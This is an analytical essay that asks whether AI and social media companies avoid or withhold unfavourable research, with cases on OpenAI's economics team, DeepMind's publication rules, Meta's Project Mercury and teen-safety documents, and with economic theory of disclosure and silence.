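A drop could also be due to chance. For a company that publishes 50 papers a year, a drop from 20% to 10% means five papers on the topic instead of ten. Even if its underlying share had fallen only to 18%, like the universities', it would publish five or fewer in about one year out of eleven. With 500 papers a year, chance would almost never produce such a drop. Small numbers are a serious problem when studying the companies critics care most about. Strauss and colleagues credit OpenAI with only 64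 papers on generative AI in more than five years, and Anthropic with 62. A single topic at one of these companies will rarely have enough papers for a before-and-after comparison.

A harmless topic can help separate avoidance from a general move toward products, provided it is as far from what the company sells as the sensitive topic is. Suppose the company's share of papers on the harmless topic fell from 20% to 14%, while the universities' share again fell from 20% to 18%. The company's share fell 4 points more than the universities' share, and fear of bad findings can't explain that difference. Subtracting it from the 8 points for the sensitive topic leaves 4 points, which could be due to avoidance or to some other cause that affects only the sensitive topic.

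### OpenAI's economic research

Economic research at OpenAI is the case with the most public evidence, though most of it is testimony. The political strategist Chris Lehane joined the company in April 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that when Brundage left that October, OpenAI disbanded his team and moved the team's economic researchers under the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, which summarizes WIRED's reporting, says that Chatterji reports to Lehane, the head of global affairs. The people measuring AI's effect on jobs therefore came under the executive responsible for OpenAI's relations with governments.

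The company was also becoming more active in politics. According to the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group critical of Lehane, OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying rose from just under $1.8 million to nearly $3 million in 2025, his first full year. It spent $1.02 million in the first quarter of 2026, more than in any previous quarter.

Tom Cunningham, an economist on the research team, left in September 2025. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), his farewell message described a tension between serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". WIRED's December report, based on four sources, said that at least one other member of the team had also left. The sources thought the company preferred to publicize good news, such as a report that its AI saved users 40 to 60 minutes a day.

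OpenAI disputed this. After Cunningham left, Jason Kwon sent staff a message defending the company as "an actor in the world". In the same message he wrote, "My POV on hard subjects is not that we shouldn't talk about them". Rob Friedlander, a spokesperson, said that the team's scope had grown and that its work covered disruptions as well as benefits.

More detailed allegations followed on April 30, 2026, in an essay by Jasmine Sun in The New York Times. As Saunders recounts, several anonymous sources told Sun that Lehane had stopped or sidelined research on five subjects: AI's environmental impact, the gender gap in ChatGPT use, the urban-rural gap in its use, how ChatGPT steers people's career decisions, and long-run economic forecasts. Sun says in *notes on AI, labor, and China* that she spent two and a half months on the essay and interviewed more than 50 people. That suggests careful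 work, but readers still can't judge what the anonymous sources knew or wanted.

Lehane replied on the record that "We want to do applied physics, not theoretical physics." Sun's sources said more bluntly that OpenAI would release nothing about a problem "until we have a solution for it." Lehane's analogy fits long-run forecasts fairly well, which even Saunders thinks may be premature for such a new technology, but not the other subjects, because counting who uses ChatGPT and checking what career advice it gives are not theoretical.

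### Does the timing point to avoidance?

The reorganization of October 2024 is more useful for the timing test than OpenAI's gradual growth into a large business, because it has a specific date. Cunningham left within a year of it. But complaints about publishing had started earlier. Brundage objected to the constraints as he left, and Fortune reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had criticized Helen Toner, then a board member, for co-writing a paper that implicitly criticized the company. Altman did this before his brief removal in 2023, and before Lehane joined. So Lehane may have enforced an old sensitivity more strictly rather than introduced a new one. This would still be avoidance, but the timing test can only detect changes.

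Saunders's account also doesn't say when each of the five projects began or stopped. Those dates would be more useful than another anonymous quotation because they would let readers check whether the decisions followed the reorganization, the increase in lobbying or something unrelated.

The most obvious innocent explanation for a gap is that the company moved resources to products. *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*, an early 2026 Financial Times report published in the Irish Times, cites ten current and former employees who said that OpenAI had taken resources from experimental work to improve the models behind ChatGPT. Staff working on video and image generation felt neglected. Jerry Tworek, who had led research on reasoning, left after the company's leaders refused him more staff and computing power to study models that keep learning after training. Mark Chen, the chief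 research officer, rejected this description and said that long-term research still received most of OpenAI's computing power and investment.

These complaints fit drift, since research on continual learning is unlikely to lead to lawsuits. But a shortage of resources explains the gaps in economic research less well, because the economics team has grown. OpenAI lists three part-time economists, three visiting doctoral students and 14 outside projects that its team supports. In a job advertisement titled *Economist*, OpenAI also seeks someone to join research on labor markets, companies and the wider economy. This growth is the company's best answer to the charge that it has lost interest in AI's economic effects, but it also makes it harder to argue that OpenAI dropped the five subjects for lack of staff.

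Specialization could explain some of the gaps on the list. Universities can make long-run forecasts, and anyone can ask ChatGPT for career advice and study the answers. But OpenAI has by far the best records of who uses ChatGPT and where, and nothing in 2024 or 2025 made outsiders better placed to study that usage.

### What OpenAI has published since

OpenAI has since published work on some of these subjects:

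| Research that OpenAI reportedly stopped or sidelined | Related work it published |
|---|---|
| Gender gap in use | Estimates based on users' names, in September 2025 and in May and June 2026 |
| Urban and rural use | Figures by country and continent, but no split between cities and countryside |
| Long-run economic forecasts | A study of near-term risks to jobs, which says it is not a forecast |

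*The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, April 2026) sorted 921 American occupations by whether AI can do much of the work, whether a person is still needed for legal, physical or personal reasons, and whether lower prices would create enough extra demand to keep people employed. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 model supplied the judgments about the need for people and the effect of prices.

The results included bad news. About 18% of jobs were in the group at highest short-term risk of automation, and another 24% were in occupations where employment might decline. A company suppressing all bad news about jobs would not have published that. Still, the framing was cautious. Axios' *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom* (2026) reported that unemployment had risen less in the highest-risk jobs than in those facing the least change. OpenAI warned in *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026)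 that this doesn't prove AI is having no effect, because the first signs may appear in hiring or wages.

OpenAI researchers co-wrote an influential earlier paper that estimated how much of each job AI could do. Richmond calls such measures "too blunt" to predict disruption, because people may still be needed and cheaper services may attract more customers. Most economists would probably agree. The new method is better economics, but it also serves the company's interest because it makes fewer jobs look threatened.

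The paper came out four months after WIRED's report, when staying silent about job losses had itself become embarrassing. It is good evidence that OpenAI had not abandoned the subject by 2026, but it can't show what OpenAI would have let Cunningham publish in the summer of 2025.

The allegation about the gender gap is the weakest of the five, at least as Saunders summarizes it, because OpenAI didn't keep the gap secret. In the month Cunningham left, OpenAI published an estimate that as many as 80% of users had been male in the first weeks after ChatGPT's launch, and that women had slightly overtaken men by June 2025, according to Axios' *The ChatGPT gender gap is closing* (2025). OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) later named countries where users with masculine names still dominate, including Pakistan and Bangladesh. Sun's sources may have meant a more detailed study, or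 one that OpenAI stopped while the gap still looked bad.

Favorable findings have continued. In November 2026, OpenAI's economic research team reported on more than 1,800 researchers in a ChatGPT pilot. Those surveyed estimated that the same work would have taken nearly twice as long without AI (EconoTimes, *OpenAI pilot participants estimate AI nearly halves research time*, 2026). OpenAI published this alongside plans to give more scientists free access. One favorable study does not prove avoidance. A critic could sort everything the team published before and after October 2024 into good, bad and mixed news, and compare the change with university economists' work on the same questions. For now, the case for avoidance at OpenAI depends mainly on insiders' accounts, and the timing adds only a little.

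### Google DeepMind's publication rules

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the newspaper that the changes were meant to protect the company's lead, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports that researchers now needed several approvals and that some papers had to wait six months. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* quotes one researcher as saying, "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use now", referring to the paper that introduced the design on which ChatGPT and its rivals depend.

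Most of this is guarding trade secrets, which isn't avoidance. But Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that, according to researchers, DeepMind had also held back work showing Google's models performing worse. That fits avoidance. DeepMind also held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, which a company interested only in looking good would have been happy to publish. Perhaps its managers feared that OpenAI would retaliate, or had become nervous about anything controversial.

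The rules came during a wider decline in publishing. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that both companies and universities published fewer papers on generative AI in 2024 than in 2023, and that the fall was especially steep at DeepMind. They point to secrecy and to DeepMind's change from a pure research laboratory into the home of Gemini, Google's main AI model. That change has affected even AlphaFold, DeepMind's widely admired system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which won a Nobel Prize. PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team* relates a July 2026 report that DeepMind had disbanded the team behind it. Fear of what AlphaFold might reveal is unlikely to have been the reason. A company that cuts research like this will probably cut awkward research too, even if it isn't trying to avoid the findings.

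An embargo also distorts the count of papers. Suppose a company finishes ten papers a month and starts delaying four of each month's papers by six months. It will publish 36 papers in the first six months instead of 60, then return to ten a month as the delayed papers come out. Someone who looked only at the first six months would see a 40% fall and might think the company had abandoned the delayed research.

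A topic's share of a company's papers can mislead too. If the embargo applies mainly to commercially valuable methods, papers on harm to users will make up a larger share of what the company publishes, even if it writes no more of them. Critics should therefore report both the number of papers on a topic and its share.

### Why did companies write less about bias?

Strauss and colleagues describe the decline in corporate research on bias in strong terms, writing that the subject "now only receives attention from academic researchers". The decline would fit strategic avoidance, since a study showing that a chatbot treats job applicants unfairly is more dangerous to the company selling the chatbot once employers are paying to use it.

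"Only" is too strong, though, because some of the work may have moved from research papers to the documents companies issue with their models, which Chalkidis and Søgaard found regularly cover discrimination. Some may also now go by another name. Strauss and colleagues observe that companies increasingly treat bias as a matter of a model's personality, while researchers used to treat it as a statistical problem in its data or training. Strauss and colleagues also put each paper in a single category, so a study of how to train a model to be fair might count as alignment.

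Scientific fashion is a less convincing explanation for the whole decline, because academics have kept writing about bias. But company researchers may follow fashions of their own, and someone who has come to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe may sincerely find bias less urgent.

Specialization is harder to rule out here than in OpenAI's case. When OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public in November 2022, companies began competing harder to sell chatbots, and university researchers could now test one themselves. Avoidance and specialization therefore both predict that companies would write less about bias from about that time.

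It would help to count tests with invented job applicants separately from studies of how a chatbot has treated real users. A specializing company would leave the tests to universities and continue the studies of real users, which require the company's own records. A company afraid of the results would have more reason to drop the studies of real users, since those could show that its product had already harmed someone.

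### Anthropic's stock market listing

Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. The listing gave the company shareholders who may sell if a study alarms them, but it gave universities no new skills or data. Because the listing is recent, critics can still choose what to count before most of the later evidence exists.

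They would need two groups of topics, both far from building a better model. Potentially damaging topics could include distorted beliefs among Claude's users, personal decisions that people hand over to Claude, and the loss of skills. Harmless topics could include how scientists use Claude and how its use varies between countries. The three explanations predict different changes:

| | Specialization | Strategic avoidance | Drift |
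|---|---|---|---|
| Damaging topics | No change linked to the listing | Research falls soon after the listing | Research falls slowly |
| Harmless topics | No change linked to the listing | Little change | Research falls slowly |

Universities and Google DeepMind could each provide a baseline. Google has been publicly listed since 2004, so its researchers have not recently gone through the same change.

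Critics should count research on job losses separately, because it isn't clear that such research hurts Anthropic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has repeatedly warned that AI could automate much white-collar work. The White House adviser David Sacks accused the company of spreading fear to shape regulation in its favor, according to eWeek. If he was right, bad news about jobs serves Anthropic's interests. A researcher who had worked at two leading AI companies told Sun that some people there worry about unemployment because unrest would be "bad for business", according to excerpts in New Savanna's *The coming AI-driven workplace apocalypse* (2026).

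The result could depend on the starting date. In March 2026, the company created the Anthropic Institute to house its teams on economics, societal impact and frontier safety, which may have led them to publish more. The company's unflattering studies of Claude conversations and of programmers' skills also came out early that year. If the company was unusually candid in 2026, a decline in 2027 might only be a return to normal. But companies prepare for a listing months ahead, so Anthropic's lawyers may have become stricter well before November. A sensible study would record 2025 and 2026 separately and then follow the company for at least two years.

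Since Anthropic publishes few papers on any one topic, critics could also watch whether it repeats particular measurements. For example, it could extend Sharma and colleagues' figures on distorted beliefs and delegated decisions to 2026 and 2027, and let outside groups study Claude conversations again on the terms it offered in its pilot. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of companies that specialize would repeat an unflattering measurement after going public, but only 20% of companies that practice strategic avoidance would. Someone who had thought specialization and avoidance equally likely should then put the probability of avoidance at 25% if Anthropic repeated the measurement and 67% if it didn't.

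Going public also gives a company a legal reason to disclose bad news, because investors can sue if it hides a serious problem. Anthropic may therefore disclose some risks in its financial filings that it would once have covered in a paper. But lawyers tend to write these warnings in general terms, so a filing could admit that some users may come to harm without estimating how many. Critics should count a filing as research only if it reports a result.

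## Did the company study the subject and keep the results to itself?

The private-research test is the strongest of the five because comparative advantage can't explain why a company would withhold the results of a study it has already finished. But a company may withhold a study to protect trade secrets or security, or for scientific reasons. In the best-known case, Meta said its study was badly designed.

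How much an unpublished study reveals depends on how far it got.

| What the company did | Possible innocent reason | What would point to avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Never began the study | Nobody thought of it, or staff were busy | Researchers proposed it and managers refused because of what it might find |
| Stopped midway | The method was failing, or money ran out | It stopped after bad early results but continued similar studies with good ones |
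| Finished and withheld the results | The method was flawed, or nobody wrote a paper | It published favorable studies that used the same method |
| Published part of the results | The rest was private or unreliable | The missing results are worse for the company than the published ones |

Stopping studies early can mislead the public even if a company publishes every study it finishes. Suppose a company runs 20 pilot studies and half of them have unfavorable results. It completes all ten of the favorable ones but only two of the others, then publishes all 12. Ten of the 12 published studies are favorable, and a search of the company's files for finished but unpublished studies would find none.

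The test also requires knowing about the favorable results a company left unpublished. A company might have finished ten favorable and ten unfavorable studies. If it published eight of the favorable ones and two of the unfavorable ones, that looks like avoidance. If it published three of each, its researchers probably just don't write many papers.

### Haugen's leaks and Project Mercury

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has had more of its internal research become public than any other social media company. *Meta's court losses spell potential trouble for AI research, consumer safety* (Vanian, 2026) reports that Meta began hiring social scientists more than a decade ago to study its effects on users. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked a large collection of internal documents, including unpublished research on how Instagram affected teenage girls.

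Vanian reports that Meta began clamping down on its research teams after Haugen came forward. Under the timing test, this counts against the company, but Meta may also have wanted to prevent leaks of any kind, which would have led it to restrict harmless research too.

The public didn't learn of one study from before the leaks until November 2025, when lawyers for American school districts described it in a lawsuit against Meta and other companies. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) summarizes their account. In 2020, in a project called Mercury, Meta's scientists worked with the survey company Nielsen to test the effects of not using Facebook. After a week without it, people reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta didn't publish the findings and called off further work.

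Morris writes in *Allegations against Meta* that the project reportedly began in 2019 and was also meant to examine political polarization and how people follow the news. So Meta doesn't seem to have planned to study only a subject on which it expected good results. It apparently withheld the results of one study and stopped the research that would have followed.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company stopped the study because its method was flawed, and he accused the plaintiffs of cherry-picking quotations. According to the school districts' lawyers, Meta had said internally that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the results. This worry is reasonable because people who give up Facebook know they have done so, and nobody can offer them a placebo. If they had read that Facebook makes people miserable, they might have expected to feel better without it and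 answered accordingly.

Some Meta employees disagreed. One researcher wrote that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Another employee worried that keeping quiet would resemble tobacco companies' silence about cigarettes.

Meta also used a similar design in its partnership with 17 academics on the 2020 election, in which some participants left Facebook and the academics published the results. Mercury may have had other flaws that Stone didn't describe, but Meta could have published it with a warning, or repeated it with a measure that depends less on people's expectations, such as how long they slept. Stone's explanation is much more believable if Meta's staff recorded their doubts before seeing the results than if they recorded them only afterwards.

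The school districts also allege that Meta told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. Their lawyers describe Mercury as a study of Facebook users in general, so it would not have settled that question. The documents were not public when the allegations appeared, so readers had only the quotations the districts' lawyers had chosen.

### Legal advice about research on teenagers

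Evidence about Meta's motives is more direct for some later research on teenagers. It comes from a lawsuit in which the District of Columbia accuses Meta of breaking consumer protection law. Meta had handed over four internal documents and then wanted them back because they contained legal advice. Judge Yvonne Williams described the documents in the D.C. Superior Court's October 2025 *Order Granting the District’s Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*.

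The documents date from November 2022 to July 2023, when Meta already faced a large group of federal lawsuits over teenagers' mental health. In two of them, researchers relayed lawyers' advice to remove parts of their research that showed Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use those parts. In the third, researchers discussed lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health. The fourth was about a presentation for executives on harmful content that teenagers saw.

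Conversations with a lawyer are normally confidential, but there is an exception for advice that furthers a crime, fraud or similar misconduct. Williams applied the exception after finding probable cause to believe that Meta had followed the advice to obscure its liability. She did not decide whether it had.

Meta called the conversations "routine, appropriate lawyer-client discussions" and said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* (2025). The District's lawyers contrasted the documents with an October 2021 interview, soon after Haugen's leaks, in which Meta's head of global affairs denied that the company commissioned research and then hid results it disliked.

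Other judges have disagreed with Williams about the same four documents. *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs* (Curley, 2026) reports that she refused to reconsider her order in January 2026. *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row* (Field, 2026) reports that, within days, a federal judge in California decided that the crime-fraud exception didn't apply. *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice, two business groups that support Meta, reports that the federal judge found that the versions from before and after the lawyers' advice both still existed. According to the brief, a California state court then ruled that advice on whether to publish research stays confidential, provided that nobody destroys evidence or conceals it in litigation.

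In July 2026 the District's Court of Appeals declined to overrule Williams. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), the court's reason was that her ruling was not a clear and indisputable error, which doesn't mean the judges agreed with it.

The private-research test depends less on who wins this argument than on what the lawyers advised. Williams noted that Meta had not challenged the accuracy of the messages. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice argue that such advice is ordinary because lawyers often stop employees from presenting a guess as the company's conclusion, or from writing "this is negligence" in their notes. The two groups cite a guide for company lawyers called *Ten Steps to Avoid Creating the Internal Document from Hell*.

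Williams understood the first two documents to describe lawyers advising researchers to remove findings because an investigator could use them. Unlike correcting an exaggeration, that doesn't make research more accurate. A company that follows such advice is practicing strategic avoidance, even if the advice is lawful and sensible. But the documents are researchers' accounts of what lawyers told them, and Meta may not have followed the advice. Comparing the two surviving versions would settle much of this, because the later one should contain the same results if the lawyers only toned down careless language.

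The California state ruling also makes the test harder to apply. Under it, plaintiffs can tell a jury that a company didn't publish a study, but they can't see the legal advice that may explain why. The best evidence of motive can therefore stay secret even after someone sues.

### Comparing internal figures with official reports

Researchers can also use lawsuits to check a company's official account of its own safety. *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026), from Georgetown University's Knight-Georgetown Institute, does this for Meta and TikTok. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess their risks each year and take effective measures against them. Chapman and Steinberg read the companies' 2025 assessments, then looked for evidence on the same safety measures in internal documents and expert reports from American lawsuits.

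They found that the assessments described many safety tools but gave little evidence that the tools worked. The companies had much better figures internally:

| Safety tool | Who had to turn it on | Share using it |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok's daily time limit | Nobody; it was on by default | 77–91% of users |
| TikTok's screen-time breaks | The user | About 1.5% of users |
| Instagram's break reminders | The user | 0.4% of teenagers |
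| Instagram's parental supervision | Parent and teenager | 0.38% of young American users |

Meta's staff had correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers would not use the break reminders. TikTok had also measured how much its tools reduced use, and its managers had set a 5% limit on the reduction they would accept for groups such as minors and excessive users. The heaviest tenth of users aged 13 to 17 spent at least 242 minutes a day on the app, so a 5% cut would be about 12 minutes. In TikTok's tests, minors' use fell by about 10 minutes on weekdays and 15 at weekends.

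Only the companies could have produced these figures, so specialization can't explain why they were missing from the public debate. Meta's omissions look selective, because its assessment for Facebook included figures that sound reassuring and left out one that doesn't. It stated that the company had removed 4.6 million pieces of content under its child sexual exploitation policy in three months, and had found almost 96% of them before anyone reported them. But it didn't disclose how few families used parental supervision, which it presented as a protection for minors.

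The companies may instead have treated the assessments as paperwork and supplied only what they thought the regulators required. TikTok's most flattering figure, the high adoption of its daily limit, comes from an expert report for the plaintiffs. If TikTok also left that figure out of its assessment, it omitted favorable results along with unfavorable ones, which fits neglect better than deliberate avoidance.

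Chapman and Steinberg acknowledge that most of the available documents support the plaintiffs' arguments, that some of the data is old, and that much of it covers only American users. Some of the totals are hard to believe. One expert reported that 13% of American minors on TikTok, or nearly 9 million, used it for more than 3.5 hours a day. Those figures imply that about 69 million minors were on TikTok, almost every child in the country. Another expert counted 10 million users above six hours a day, and Chapman and Steinberg presume these were American minors. But the group above six hours can't be larger than the group above 3.5 hours, so the experts were probably describing different populations. The adoption rates in the table don't depend on these totals.

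In July, *Measuring Risk II* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) extended the comparison to Snap and YouTube. Snap's assessment didn't disclose how many teenagers used its parental controls. According to the plaintiffs, fewer than 0.33% did. The initial goal of the controls, according to an internal discussion, was "to have a feature we can point regulators, interested parents, and press to".

YouTube's internal messages, by contrast, suggest that it had not evaluated whether its screen-time reminders helped people manage their use. If so, it had no results to withhold. The lack of a study may reflect indifference or fear of the answer, but the private-research test can't show which.

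### Do verdicts teach companies not to look?

In March 2026, juries in two states found against Meta within a day of each other. The New Mexico jury found that the company had failed to protect minors from sexual predators and misled the public about safety. It ordered Meta to pay $375 million, according to Harvard Gazette's *Social media firms lost two bellwether cases, but future remains unclear*. The Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had negligently designed their products and harmed a young woman who started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. It held Meta 70% responsible. Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* puts the total award at $6 million.

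Internal research was part of the evidence. Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Cases Rewrite Playbook, Sidestep Free Speech Shield* (2026) mentions a July 2020 report that listed weaknesses in Instagram, such as how hard it was to report a disappearing video. In internal emails, staff explained that Meta had left some of Facebook's safeguards out of Instagram to avoid slowing its growth. Brian Boland, a former Facebook executive who testified at both trials, told Vanian that the company's research seemed to contradict its public image.

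A lawyer at another company could conclude that it is safer not to do such research. Vanian writes that OpenAI and Anthropic, which hired many researchers to study AI's effects on users and publish the results, must now ask whether such work is in their interest. Lawsuits make the question urgent. Futurism's *Bells Tolling* reports that people harmed after using chatbots, or their families, are suing OpenAI, Google and Character.AI, and that their core argument is the same in each case, that the product itself is defective.

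An invented example shows when ignorance would pay. A company thinks there is a 50% chance that its product harms people, and could find out with a study that costs $2 million. If the product is harmful and the company leaves it unchanged, it will pay $40 million in damages if it never studied the problem, or $100 million if a jury sees that it knew. Fixing the product would avoid the damages. The table gives the company's expected cost, assuming that it fixes any harm it finds:

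| Situation | Without a study | With a study |
|---|---|---|
| A fix costs $10 million | $20 million | $7 million |
| A fix costs $80 million | $20 million | $42 million |
| A fix costs $80 million, and a company that didn't test pays as much as one that knew | $50 million | $42 million |

Doing the study and skipping it cost the company the same when the fix costs $36 million. If the fix costs less, the company should do the study. If it costs $80 million, skipping the study saves $22 million. This fits the observation by Bak-Coleman and colleagues that companies often disclose the problems they can afford to fix. The example leaves out one reason to do the study, since a reassuring result could help the company in court.

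In the last row, the law holds companies responsible for what testing would have revealed. Ignorance no longer reduces the damages, and a study is worthwhile whenever the fix costs less than $96 million. If the fix costs more than that, the company could still save up to $2 million by skipping the study, so the law would also need a modest fine for failing to test.

American law may already discourage ignorance somewhat. In the Bloomberg Government analysis, the lawyer Justin Daniels and the privacy consultant Jodi Daniels warn that companies can face massive liability for failing to consider and disclose the unintended effects of their designs. Courts also sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. A company that stops doing research could therefore miss its chance to prevent harm and still be held liable.

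The New Mexico verdict rested partly on what Meta told the public. A company can close the gap between what it knows and what it says by learning less or by saying more. Publishing the research would have made it harder to accuse Meta of deception, though it might have encouraged other lawsuits.

A duty to disclose works only if regulators specify what companies must disclose. Meta and TikTok already had a duty to assess their risks when they left out the figures that Chapman and Steinberg found. Regulators could, for example, require companies to report the share of teenagers who use each safety tool and how late-night use changed after the tool was introduced. They can also punish poor assessments. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design broke the law, and it criticized the company's risk assessment.

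It is too early to know which lesson AI companies have drawn from the verdicts. Anthropic let outsiders study Claude conversations from April and May 2026, after both verdicts, so at least one company was still allowing this kind of research. The complaints about OpenAI's sidelined economic studies began before the verdicts, so the verdicts can't have been the original cause.

### Appeals and settlements

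Higher courts could still weaken the incentive by overturning the verdicts. A Los Angeles judge refused to set aside the $6 million award, but Meta and YouTube appealed in July, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) and *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor, told the Harvard Gazette that he expected them to rely on Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post.

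After the jury's verdict in New Mexico, a judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million to address harm to children, according to Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids*. A separate order, described in ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026), came from a case about privacy and content moderation on Facebook. In August, a federal appeals court refused to stop a trial of claims by state attorneys general, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Celebrates Yet Another Court Order* (2026).

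TikTok and Snap settled with the young woman before the Los Angeles trial began, and in May 2026 Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap all settled with a school district in Kentucky. Cohen thinks a master settlement covering all or most of the cases becomes more attractive as the risks accumulate. Such a settlement could compensate many people, but it could also end the trials that have made internal research public. The 1998 American tobacco settlement preserved public access by requiring companies to put their internal documents online.

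### Late evidence about a few companies

The public learned about Project Mercury five years after the study. By then Meta had changed its products and safety tools, and teenagers who had used Facebook in 2020 were adults. Evidence this old can help establish what a company did, but it comes too late to protect the people the research was about.

Leaks and lawsuits also give a biased sample of the company's work. Whistleblowers leak what alarms them, and plaintiffs quote what helps their case. Neither has much reason to publicize favorable studies that the company never released, but the test requires those studies to distinguish avoidance from a general failure to publish. Meta could supply them, and the case for avoidance would be weaker if it showed that it had shelved equally careful studies with good results.

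A company that has never been sued will usually look better on this test than Meta, whatever its files contain. Suppose that avoidance and specialization are equally likely, and that the public has only a 10% chance of learning about an avoiding company's withheld study within five years. Five years without a leak should then lower the probability of avoidance only from 50% to 47%. The test is even less likely to detect avoidance by a company that never starts a study, because there are no results to leak.

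## What can an outsider infer when a company publishes nothing?

Leaks and lawsuits have revealed what a few companies withheld, but for most companies and topics, outsiders know only that no study has appeared. Buyers face a similar problem when a seller says nothing about a product's quality, and economists have studied it since about 1980. What buyers should conclude depends mostly on how sure they are that the seller knows the quality.

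### When everyone knows that the company has looked

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a monopolist selling closed boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted the apples. He can say as little as he likes, but he can't lie. If he says a box holds at least six apples, buyers conclude that it holds exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they conclude the box is empty. He therefore does best by stating the true number.

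Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can hide facts but can't misstate them. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism", assuming the salesman withholds only unfavorable facts, so the salesman discloses everything.

Economists call this *unraveling*. Golding (1982), in *Disclosure of Product Quality Under Imperfect Information*, supposes many sellers whose quality is spread evenly between the worst and the best. On a scale from 0 to 100, buyers who know nothing about a seller's quality will pay for a quality of 50, so every seller above 50 gains by disclosing. The remaining sellers average 25, so those between 25 and 50 disclose too, and this continues until only the very worst sellers have no reason to disclose.

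If the theory held for AI, a company couldn't gain by hiding how many of its users become dependent on its chatbot once people knew it had measured this. People would assume the worst, so any company with a better figure than that would publish it.

However, Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, list eight assumptions behind unraveling, several of which rarely hold. One is that buyers draw the right conclusion from silence. In experiments by Jin, Luca and Martin, described in *Study suggests consumers assume product quality may be higher than it is*, people disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and recipients weren't suspicious enough of the silence. If buyers treat a silent seller as average, every seller below 50 will keep quiet. Silence from a company that has done the research would then mean that its results are below average, but not necessarily terrible.

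Another assumption is that disclosure creates no new risk for the company. Customers can leave on suspicion alone, but people who sue over a harm need evidence, and a published study would supply it. So a company may prefer to publish nothing, even if everyone then suspects the worst.

Even a company with relatively good results may keep quiet. Dranove and Jin explain that no cigarette maker wanted to discuss long-term harm, although some cigarettes were less harmful than others, because the subject would have reduced demand for all of them. A company whose chatbot causes less dependence than its rivals' might likewise prefer that nobody think about dependence. It might also worry that if it publishes a good figure this year, people will expect another next year, when the figure could be worse.

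### When the company may not have looked

Milgrom noted that his argument requires buyers to be able to check the claim "I have reported everything I know." They usually can't check it. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold facts that would move the share price without changing what the company earns. One of his answers was that investors can't tell whether a manager has any such facts. A manager with bad news can therefore stay silent and look the same as one who has no news.

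*Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) gives the example of a PhD student looking for a job. If a journal responds well to her paper, she tells employers. If it rejects the paper, she can stay silent, because employers can't tell whether she was rejected, is still waiting for an answer, or never submitted it.

The same reasoning gives a figure for AI companies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a study of some topic has a 40% chance of a bad result, and that companies publish good results and hide bad ones. Each company has a 50% chance of having studied the topic. Out of 100 such companies:

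1. 50 study the topic and 50 don't.
2. Of the 50 that do, 30 get good results and publish them, while 20 get bad results and hide them.
3. This leaves 70 silent companies, the 20 with bad results and the 50 that never looked.
4. The chance that a silent company is hiding a bad result is 20 out of 70, or 29%.

Now suppose that each company has a 95% chance of having studied the topic. Out of 100 companies, on average, 95 study it, of which 57 publish good results and 38 hide bad ones. The other five never looked, so 43 companies are silent, and the chance that any given one is hiding a bad result is 38 out of 43, or 88%.

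Suppose *s* is the chance that a company studied the topic, and *b* is the chance that a study finds a bad result. The chance that a silent company is hiding a bad result is then *sb* / (1 − *s*(1 − *b*)). In the table, *b* is always 40%. The last column assumes that the studies are accurate and that 40% of unstudied products are harmful.

| Chance that the company studied the topic | Chance that a silent company is hiding a bad result | Chance that a silent company's product is harmful |
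|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 43% |
| 50% | 29% | 57% |
| 80% | 62% | 77% |
| 95% | 88% | 93% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

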